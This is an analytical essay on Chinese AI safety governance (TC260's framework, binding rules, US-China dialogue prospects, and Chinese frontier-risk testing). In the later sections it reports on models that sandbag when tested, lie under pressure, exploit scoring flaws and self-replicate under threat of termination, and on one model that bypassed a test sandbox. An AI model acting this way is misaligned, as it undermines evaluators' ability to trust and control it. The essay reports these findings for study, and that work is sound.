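Under inherent risks, TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services. A hospital that can no longer update its software has a safety problem, but the cause is an export control rather than a flaw in a model. The entry is a counterpart to CAISI's duty to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI, and both bring the two governments' rivalry into documents about safety.

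Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when a system goes wrong in use. TC260 starts with agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, misread its instructions or act on false information in its memory. TC260 then covers robots, because they can injure people and because people may become emotionally dependent on robots that provide care.

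TC260 gives cyber attacks their own heading among the application risks. It warns that people with little skill can now run complex attacks by giving AI orders in plain language, and that an agent might start an attack by itself while pursuing a legitimate task. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, raised a similar concern in September 2026, writing that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure.

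Derivative risks are AI's wider effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and they include AI escaping human control. According to a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, several entries in version 3.0 are missing from American documents, including the loss of cultural diversity, the strain that AI puts on carbon targets, and "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their tastes.

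Loss of control appears in all three of the framework's risk classes. A model that refuses to shut down is an inherent risk, an agent that attacks a network unprompted is an application risk, and AI beyond human control is a derivative risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* notes that the framework also recognises the possibility of advanced AI obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power. A reader looking for a single heading on loss of control would underestimate how much of the framework deals with it.

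### Grading a system by its use

TC260 grades risks by application setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC, a European standards project in China, translates the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A draft standard, which Mok (2026) dates to 15 July 2026 in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, would turn this grading into a procedure for individual applications. According to the business publication China Briefing, assessors would judge how likely and how severe each risk is, and the strictest applicable grade would become the overall grade.

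Suppose a village clinic and a provincial health service use the same language model. The clinic has it draft replies to 50 patient messages a day, and a nurse reads each reply before sending it. The provincial service lets it book or cancel appointments and answer 500,000 messages a day without review.

Both settings are medical, so a mistake could delay treatment. "Level of intelligence" is a looser term, but if it includes how much a system does alone, the provincial service scores higher. Scale makes the biggest difference. If the model gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 messages, the provincial service will send 50 dangerous replies a day. The clinic's version will send one about every 200 days, and the nurse will probably notice it.

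An assessor might therefore rate the clinic's system moderate. The provincial system might be rated considerable for leaks of personal data and major for physical harm to patients, which would make it major overall. These grades are illustrative, and officials could draw the lines elsewhere. Under the American executive order of June 2026, by contrast, the model would have the same status in both places, because that status depends on its hacking abilities.

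Grading by use also misses attackers who download an open-weight model and run it at home, because the draft standard applies to applications and these attackers don't submit one for grading. Elsewhere in its framework, TC260 acknowledges that the safeguards of open models are unreliable.

### What each version added

The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) covered only inherent and application risks. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025 (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*), added derivative risks, such as threats to employment, and principles for trustworthy AI. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, describes these changes in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026). Version 2.0 also added the five grades of risk, while the first version had only introduced the idea of grading AI systems.

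The examples also became more specific. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists entries in version 2.0 ranging from deepfakes and carbon emissions to the spread of weapons knowledge and AI becoming self-aware. An earlier China Daily report quotes TC260's warning that extremists could learn from models how to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

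Version 3.0 gives agents and robots separate headings and adds an appendix on managing agents. OhmyNews compares the rules for agents to personnel management. Under these rules, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve high-risk actions, and the operator should withdraw the agent's credentials when it goes out of service.

Version 3.0 still lists bias, privacy leaks and invented facts. TC260 has lengthened the list without ranking the entries, so the framework alone can't show which risk officials would drop if money ran short. The framework does seem to influence later rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that version 2.0 might serve as a foundation for future policy, partly because so many of China's leading technical bodies and companies had worked on it. Ten months after that version introduced the five grades, TC260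 issued the draft standard that would apply them.

### Which rules are binding

Companies can ignore the framework without breaking the law. Wen calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow, and stresses that it isn't mandatory. China's binding rules are narrower, and the World Internet Conference study lists the main ones:

| Document | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Voluntary guidance |
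| Interim measures on generative AI services | July 2023 | Binding |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | March 2025 | Binding |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | April 2026 | Binding |
| Implementation opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Government policy with duties for developers |
| Standard for grading AI applications | Draft, July 2026 | Not in force |
| National standard on agent safety | Drafting has begun | Mandatory once adopted |

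The rule on human-like services covers companion chatbots. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, though regulators softened several other requirements in the final text, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The agent policy of May 2026 is harder to classify. The cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued it together and named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard says it requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should keep the final say over decisions. However, the policy was issued as "opinions", which Chinese ministries generally use to set direction, leaving penalties to other laws. The planned national standard would be firmer,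 and Tse says it would be the world's first mandatory standard on agent safety. A Chinese standards body has already mapped 11 threats from agents in a 90-page report and proposed eight new standards.

The order in which these rules appeared is better evidence of Chinese priorities than the length of TC260's list. In 2023 the government regulated what chatbots may say. It regulated the labelling of synthetic content in 2025 and AI companions in 2026. Loss of control entered policy only with the May 2026 document on agents, when companies were already selling agents to the public.

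### Political control and the pull of growth

A critic can object, with good evidence, that "safety" in these documents also means protecting the government from its citizens. Singer and colleagues found that the evaluations under the 2023 measures mainly serve to prevent politically sensitive output, and OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 lists "cognitive warfare" and illegal information that threatens the state's "ideological security". TC260 treats it as a technical failure when a model produces "illegal information", whether the text is a bomb recipe or a forbidden opinion. The same tools can protect both the public and the government. For example, a system that traces a fake video to its maker can catch a fraudster or identify someone who mocked an official.

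The Chinese reply rests on sovereignty. According to OhmyNews, the principles for trustworthy AI in version 3.0 include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. By this reasoning, each state decides what is unlawful within its borders, and foreigners have no right to remove items from another country's list. A defender could add that Western governments also worry about models' output, since CAISI counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives and the European code covers harmful manipulation.

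Those comparisons have some force, but sovereignty only determines who makes the rule. It doesn't make a banned opinion dangerous in the way a scam is. A scam victim loses money, while the government itself is often the one that stands to lose from a critical answer about it. A Chinese model's pass mark on a "safety" test may combine results for both kinds of content, so it would be useful to a foreign institute only if the Chinese testers published separate results for fraud, violence and political content.

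The other charge is that growth comes before caution. TC260 does name innovation as the top priority, and it recommends "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies can make mistakes without the usual consequences. OhmyNews says these come with conditions for exempting firms from liability. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the cyberspace regulator's technical centre, acknowledged that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and regular professional testing of how strong safeguards are. The national radio website, 央广网, reported his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

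Wen replies that safety measures should match the specific risks that appear as innovation proceeds, and that without safety, innovation "could become a potentially destructive force". Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies says in the 央广网 report that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks, with tests that change as the technology does.

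This is a sensible way to handle harms that begin small and leave time for correction. It offers much less protection if the first serious failure is irreversible, so Zeng's writing group wants dangerous-capability evaluations and preset limits before deployment in such cases. TC260's general principles are vaguer and call for timely measures against risks to human survival and for research into common rules on catastrophic risk.

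## Four views on whether the two sides can work together

TC260 wants research into common rules on catastrophic risk, which would need other countries' agreement. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Observers disagree about how much further the two governments can go, and their views don't split neatly by country. Some think the rivalry rules out almost everything except talking. Others expect fear of a common catastrophe to overcome the rivalry. A third group would settle for starting with a common vocabulary, and a fourth blames the difficulty on how both governments are organised.

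### Rivalry leaves room for little more than talks

Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. After the September summit, he told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to the US government-funded broadcaster VOA.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire puts China about eight months behind the United States, close enough to believe it can catch up. He argues that China therefore worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with a dangerous model, and will treat safety talks as a way to obtain technology. In his view, China would refuse any limit that slowed it down, and if it did accept one, the United States couldn't verify that it was complying.

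His best evidence is the first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. By his account, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. Four attendees gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

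Senior Trump administration officials also doubt that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that Chinese state media accuse Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Wu Xinbo, who heads international studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned in September that the United States might be using AI talks as a new way to delay China's progress, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper.

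One dialogue can't leave China both closer to the American AI frontier and further from it, so at least one side has misjudged who would gain. Either suspicion can do damage even if it is wrong, because it gives a government reason to send diplomats but not engineers.

McGuire accepts that a biological weapon made with AI could be catastrophic for both countries, and that they will eventually have to work together on such risks. But he wants the US first to tighten export controls until its AI lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply with them because the US could use its superior models to expose cheating.

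This remedy is the weakest part of his case. McGuire himself reports that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and a longer American lead would give them more reason to think so. He also doesn't explain how better models would detect, for example, a secret training run.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reply to McGuire that the dialogue shouldn't be a negotiation. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Verification is a problem only if somebody promises something. A lab that learns a better test can use it whether or not the foreign lab is honest about everything else.

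In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If it happens, the exchange would go somewhat beyond what the summit produced, and so beyond the limit McGuire suggested.

### Both sides fear the same catastrophes

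*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished without endorsing, is more hopeful. It lists four dangers that very different governments now name: cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't control. It says governments could begin with narrow measures against these, such as tests before release and a duty to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The article argues that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with similar practical steps and acquired larger institutions later.

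Prominent Chinese scientists share these fears. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University signed statements on "red lines" for AI alongside Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yao warning that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Zeng Yi telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI is an American institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding such remarks, but both men made them publicly.

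People with more power are also afraid. China's state security minister warned in September that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that this matched private thinking in Xi's government. If the party fears for its own rule, it has a selfish reason to cooperate. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), written by three American researchers just back from China, also presents preventing loss of control as a common cause.

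The Cold War is the favourite precedent for cooperation. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told Chinese state television that the United States and the Soviet Union, though opposed on much else, worked together in the 1950s to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one. Likewise, he said, no country wants AI to take over. Tech Policy Press published a more cautious version of the argument, which calls the Soviet case instructive but not completely analogous.

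McGuire, who used to work on arms control with Russia, reads the same history differently. He says nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which the two powers agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months. If he is right, both sides must feel a shared fear vividly before it changes policy. That may have started to happen in 2026, when alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to explore an emergency channel months before the September summit.

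The two governments can also fear the same event without fearing the same culprit. If a terrorist makes a pathogen, or an AI system escapes everyone's control, the danger comes from outside both governments. But each government suspects the other of cyber attacks and mass manipulation, which make up half of the GCSP list.

Even the fear of losing control doesn't remove the incentive to race. Li Yan, in HK01's *習近平訪美* (2026), describes a prisoner's dilemma in which calls to slow down grow louder while everyone speeds up, because nobody will pause alone. Li directs technology and cybersecurity research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Bessent illustrated her point on 8 September when he said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress.

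The GCSP article also overstates how far the two governments' rules have converged. The rules differ more than the governments' lists of dangers do. The article proposes extra scrutiny for models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations, and says TC260 has a tier for advanced systems near that threshold. But TC260's five grades of risk depend on a system's setting, intelligence and scale of use. The American bill the article cites is a discussion draft, and Trump's executive order of June 2026 selects models by their hacking ability.

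### A common vocabulary before common priorities

Liu Chong, who heads a technology and strategy centre at CICIR, thinks the two governments can start working together without settling which danger comes first. He made his proposal just after the September summit, and the South Korean news agency Newspim summarises it. Under his plan, the two countries could keep competing without adopting the same industrial policy or sharing core technology and model parameters. They would need terms and criteria that officials, companies and researchers on both sides understand in the same way.

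Liu wants answers on how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop a model's training. He would prefer responses that grow stronger as the risk rises, rather than fixed red lines, because the technology changes so quickly.

His best argument is that even a simple warning system fails without agreed definitions, and American analysts already differ over what would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

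Suppose an American company's AI agent enters a Chinese hospital's network, copies nothing and leaves. If the US government uses Chan's test, it won't tell China. If the Chinese government uses Triolo's test and later finds the intrusion, it may take the US government's silence as proof of an attack. This could happen whether or not either government ranks pathogens above fraud.

Some of the vocabulary the two sides need to work together already exists. Xiao Qian, in an article for Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, suggests borrowing the International AI Safety Report's division of risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Different priorities could also give the two sides more to exchange. In *中美AI博弈*, another article for HK01, Li Yan says China has experience in regulating synthetic content and AI agents, while the United States has experience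 in deploying advanced models safely and sharing information between government and companies.

The two governments have also agreed before without trading concessions. In November 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government already favoured this restraint for its own reasons, so the two sides had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. McGuire replies that nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which either side would give up the advantages of AI. This is a good objection to using the declaration as a model for arms control, but a weaker objection to comparing definitions or test methods, because that work doesn't require either army to give anything up.

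Liu's plan depends on separating vocabulary from priorities, but that isn't possible for some of his questions. Deciding when a developer must stop training means deciding how much progress to give up to reduce a given risk. Defining "incident" could raise a similar problem if Beijing wanted the term to cover the illegal political content that TC260 counts as a danger.

The plan also gives the American side more to do. Liu says American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their most advanced models are closed, and that mature safety techniques should become public goods. An American official who already fears leaks will take this as a request for access. The proposal is more convincing for terms that only describe an event, such as unauthorised entry to a network, than for terms that would oblige someone to act.

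### Neither government has one body to do the work

The Asia Society paper blames an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals. In Washington, CAISI knows how to test models but can't decide what happens to them. The security agencies have more power but are less suited to judging a model's behaviour outside their own fields. The Treasury leads the talks with only a small staff. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024, is not part of the new process centred on cyber attack.

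China's foreign ministry can negotiate, but can't give orders to the cyberspace regulator, the economic planners or the army. The institutes that test models have no authority over policy. CnAISDA may be the most obvious partner for foreign institutes, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that it had no dedicated staff or budget, although an official from the planning commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed it.

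If the two presidents agreed that no model should help anyone make a nerve agent, somebody would have to write a test, run it on unreleased models, decide which score was too high, and make a company act on the result. Neither government has brought these jobs together. The Asia Society paper argues that without a system for doing them, a leaders' agreement produces "a channel rather than a process". Triolo sees the same difficulty with incident warnings, because a government can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. Both countries would first need rules that make companies report incidents.

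The paper says the 2024 Geneva channel ended mainly because generalists ran it and technical expertise was lacking, but this is open to question. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander, and the Carnegie Endowment all say that the Americans brought technical experts. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's North American department led China's delegation, but the science and industry ministries and the cyberspace regulator also took part. Geopolitechs adds that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington. If so, China chose its delegation to suit that aim, which a better evaluation agency would not have changed.

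The gap may be partly political, since the White House sidelined CAISI and Beijing chose a network over a single institute. The Asia Society paper says mistrust and competition remain fundamental. Its narrower claim, that even willing governments would need time to build what they lack, holds up well. The paper estimates that this would take at least one or two years. It suggests CBRN risk as perhaps the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants weapons knowledge to reach third parties.

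### Beijing's preferred forum and the Western reply

China officially holds that the world should govern AI together, with the United Nations in the main role. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 15 September that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and called for "true multilateralism", ETV Bharat reported. Two weeks later he also described talks with Washington as an "important pathway" for global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

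Supporters of this position demand that other countries not shut China out, whether by cutting its supply chains or by putting safety standards under one bloc's control. They also demand that developing countries get a share of the technology and a say in its rules. Li lists China's offers to these countries, including a fund to build up their AI capacity and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. In a survey of Chinese opinion by the newsletter AI Safety in China, one expert also rejects a closed club of technological powers.

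Li argues for including poorer countries on practical grounds: if they lack computing power and trained people, they may govern AI badly, and the resulting dangers will reach everyone else. This is a serious argument because a criminal can run an open-weight model in any country. However, it supports providing those countries with training and equipment more than it supports giving the UN the main role in technical work. Beijing could also gain influence, since the proposed organisation would probably be based in Shanghai.

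Western specialists answer that a broad forum would dilute technical work. Few governments can test whether a model can help someone make nerve agents, and a meeting of all governments would spend much of its time on trade, development and access to chips. MacCarthy and Schonander hold a similar view. They want a short list of technical risks and a strictly non-regulatory format, and they would keep China's proposed world body on a separate track if it goes ahead at all.

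This is a good reason to keep a forum small, but not to exclude China. The Network began with ten members, and adding China, which has several testing laboratories, would not have made it unwieldy. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves call China's absence unfortunate. Anyone who defends the exclusion has to rely on McGuire's argument about rivalry.

### The questions in dispute

Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found strong and moderate overlap, which suggests that the two sides order their priorities differently rather than holding conflicting ones. But documents only show which risks governments name, and priorities conflict when one side sees the other's remedy as a harm. For example, Washington treats export controls on chips as a security measure, while TC260 lists them among the risks. There is no such conflict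 over nerve agents, so whether the priorities conflict may depend on the risk.

Liu's argument implies that joint tests don't need shared priorities. Two institutes could measure how well a model breaks into computers even if one ranks hacking first and the other ranks it fifth, provided they agree on the task and how to score it. But each would have to assign scarce experts to the work, and an institute that ranks a danger low may not want to.

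Sharing some material could help a rival. Liu would exclude model parameters, and MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude access to American models. Test methods are harder to judge, because a developer can also use a test for dangerous chemistry skills to measure its model's progress. McGuire's fear is reasonable for some of this material and exaggerated for the rest, so the two sides have to decide item by item what to share.

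Officials can commit their governments, but trade disputes can stop them from meeting. The scientists who signed the red-lines statements have the expertise and some mutual trust, but no authority to negotiate. The Asia Society paper predicts a mix of official and scientific contact, with technical exchanges under political supervision. This would require each government to name the people who will do the testing.

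## How far the two sides differ on weapons risk and loss of control

Since early 2024, Chinese bodies have put AI-assisted weapons and loss of control into official guidance and started testing models for both, so a British or American institute that wants to compare tests for biological or chemical danger could find a Chinese partner with tests of its own. The common claim that only Western governments worry about AI-assisted weapons had some truth in early 2024, though it was truer of loss of control. Chinese bodies still test less than the British and American institutes do, and no Chinese rule in force makes a developer act on a bad result.

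### Forty-four documents from early 2024

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These included national laws and policies, company white papers and the technical papers that developers publish with new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them in the original. The team left out international declarations and think-tank reports to focus on how officials and companies describe AI to audiences at home.

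The researchers read each document line by line and marked 430 passages that named a risk or a way of governing AI. Two of them then separately judged how far the American and Chinese passages on each subject agreed, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also clear differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings.

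The Chinese and American documents overlapped strongly on reliability and on telling users how a system works, but weakly on privacy. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, a category that combines weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-replication. On CBRN risk alone, Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap", although the risk came up more often in the American documents. They found little concern in the Chinese documents about AI's powers of persuasion. They found some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much less than in the American documents.

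The two sides also differed over what makes a weapons-related answer dangerous. CAICT included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in its safety test, but filed them under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, the question was how much a model adds to what someone could already find on the internet. A model that gives a textbook account of a well-known poison would probably fail a content test, even though it may add nothing to what is already online. A content test could also miss a model that helps a novice by answering a dozen innocent-looking laboratory questions.

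These findings describe 2024, and the American side draws heavily on one document, Biden's order, which President Trump has since revoked. Executive branch texts supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. The researchers didn't measure how consistently different readers would classify the same passage. Official texts have since moved in opposite directions on loss of control. CAISI's 2025 mandate doesn't mention it, while TC260 has sharpened its warnings with each version of its framework.

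### How TC260's wording changed

In its first framework, in 2024, TC260 stated that nobody could rule out AI one day obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a principle. Sheehan and Singer read that version as a sign of growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

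In version 3.0, TC260 now treats part of the danger as current. It writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether the technology develops beyond what humans can foresee and control. It also cites industry reports of models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less trustworthy, which is a practical problem for anyone who tests models, in China or the West.

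Version 2.0 warns that extremists could learn from models how to make weapons, a concern British and American officials would recognize. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) treat this as one of two routes to catastrophe that TC260 acknowledges. The other is AI that escapes its creators' control and gathers resources. They also point to the national emergency plan of February 2025, which puts AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases, and conclude that the Chinese authorities are taking catastrophic risk seriously.

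Other official texts support that conclusion less well. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the government's arms control white paper mentions AI combined with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but no other CBRN or cyber misuse. Issue #23 of the newsletter noted that TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies don't explicitly address risks from the most advanced models. The officials who listed AI beside earthquakes may have had more ordinary failures in mind. A year later, the newsletter reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

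### A framework with yellow and red lines

The best evidence that Chinese concern is more than wording comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA. In July 2025 it released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, the research group Brian Tse runs. The framework is a voluntary template for developers, similar to the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, in which a developer says in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerously capable.

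The framework sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

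Zhang and colleagues quote one red line in biology as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework prescribes standard question sets to check for this, such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers research skills. A high score is a reason for a warning because it can show that the model has knowledge someone would need to acquire such an agent. That person would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, so the score can't prove that the model has crossed the red line.

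Under the framework, developers should predict a model's abilities before they build it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. They should consider where the model will run and who might misuse it, as well as what it can do. This resembles TC260's practice of grading a system by its use, applied here to catastrophic risks.

### What the Shanghai laboratory found

In July 2025, the laboratory published its first technical report applying the framework. It tested leading models in seven areas, and none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for hacking. In biology and chemistry, the testers couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

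*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the work in five of the seven areas. It lists 13 models, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Seven of the 13 are open-weight.

| Area | What the testers did | Main published result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Had models find hidden text on practice servers and attack 32 simulated environments | Models solved easy and middling tasks but failed those that needed long planning |
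| Biology and chemistry | Had models find errors in laboratory procedures and answer questions on hazardous knowledge; checked for refusals | In 2025, most models possibly in the yellow zone; no update in 2026 |
| Persuasion | Had models try to change other models' opinions in conversation | Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones |
| Deception | Looked for lies under pressure and deliberate underperformance; trained models on slightly flawed data | Flaws in 1–5% of the data could cause dishonesty on other subjects |
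| Uncontrolled AI research | Let agents build up their own memories and tools | Agents exploited flaws in their scoring and reused unsafe tools; reminders gave only superficial protection |
| Self-replication | Had models copy themselves to other machines, now also under threat of termination | Some dangerous failures when resources were short |
| Collusion | Had groups of agents trick targets out of money or information | No update in 2026 |

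The finding on deception is probably the most useful outside the laboratory. If a company adapts a model with 10,000 examples, 100 to 500 flawed ones might make it dishonest about subjects the examples didn't cover. This matters for loss of control, because operators can't correct a system that misreports what it is doing. It also matters for everyday products, because a business could accidentally make a chatbot dishonest by retraining it on biased customer feedback.

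The testers also tried remedies. One method reduced how far persuasion shifted models' opinions by up to 62%, without reducing the models' general capability. For hacking, they set an attacking AI against a defending one in repeated rounds, and the defending AI got better at repairing software flaws.

The reassuring result on hacking is now out of date. The testers included only models available by 31 January 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the sandbox (a closed test environment) in which UK AISI was testing it. Chinese officials were warning in general terms about the same behaviour that the British institute found in this Chinese model.

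The weapons results also don't measure uplift, and neither do the American DualChem questions. The Shanghai testers probably had only the public versions of companies' closed models, whose refusals can hide what the models can do. CAISI often receives versions with fewer safeguards. Liu and colleagues added no new results on biology or chemistry, so the laboratory's published evidence on those dangers covers only models released by mid-2025.

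The laboratory used Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, according to AI Frontiers. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers, and the software runs the tasks and keeps a log. Two institutes that both use it can rerun each other's tests fairly easily if they also share the tasks. But testers choose their own questions, which could be about pathogens or about forbidden political opinions. Anyone can download Inspect, so the laboratory's choice is evidence of similar methods but not of contact between the two institutes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and saw the laboratory's findings as a sign that Chinese testers were converging with British and American ones on both risks and methods.

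### CAICT, BAAI and Concordia's monitor

CAICT's record is more uneven. Its original safety benchmark covered topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, pointed out that CAICT's May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Judging by their titles, the original topics seem to test a model's attitudes, so the scores would reveal little about its abilities even if CAICT published them.

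In November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high-risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could use the models to produce complete attack code, which is close to what British and American testers mean by "uplift". AI Safety in China summarizes the results more bleakly, reporting that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks.

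According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, CAICT then released version 2.0 of its benchmark on 10 February 2026, adding a section on frontier safety that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The new version keeps the older content tests and adds tests for specific industries, such as energy. Two years earlier, CAICT had treated dangerous chemistry as a kind of illegal content, so the new section fills part of the gap Siddiqui and colleagues found.

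The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) has produced much less evidence on dangerous capabilities. AI Frontiers describes it mainly as a convener and a hub for technical work in Beijing, and attributes risk testing to the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT. So China has fewer established testers of catastrophic risk than CnAISDA's membership list suggests.

The broadest regular monitoring comes from a non-state organization, Concordia AI. In late 2025 it launched a platform that tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as China's first such platform focused on catastrophic risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had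 risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

A severalfold rise in an index doesn't mean that disaster has become several times more likely. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in method may account for part of the increase. The platform's results are useful for comparing models, but they don't show what Chinese officials consider important. Concordia also co-wrote the Shanghai framework and publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, so much of the English-language evidence of Chinese concern comes from a group that works to increase that concern.

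### Compulsory tests that leave weapons out

China has a compulsory assessment before release, which neither Britain nor the US federal government has. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment. A national standard of April 2025 lists 31 risks to check, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Checking for these risks does not require measuring whether the model helps a novice make a weapon.

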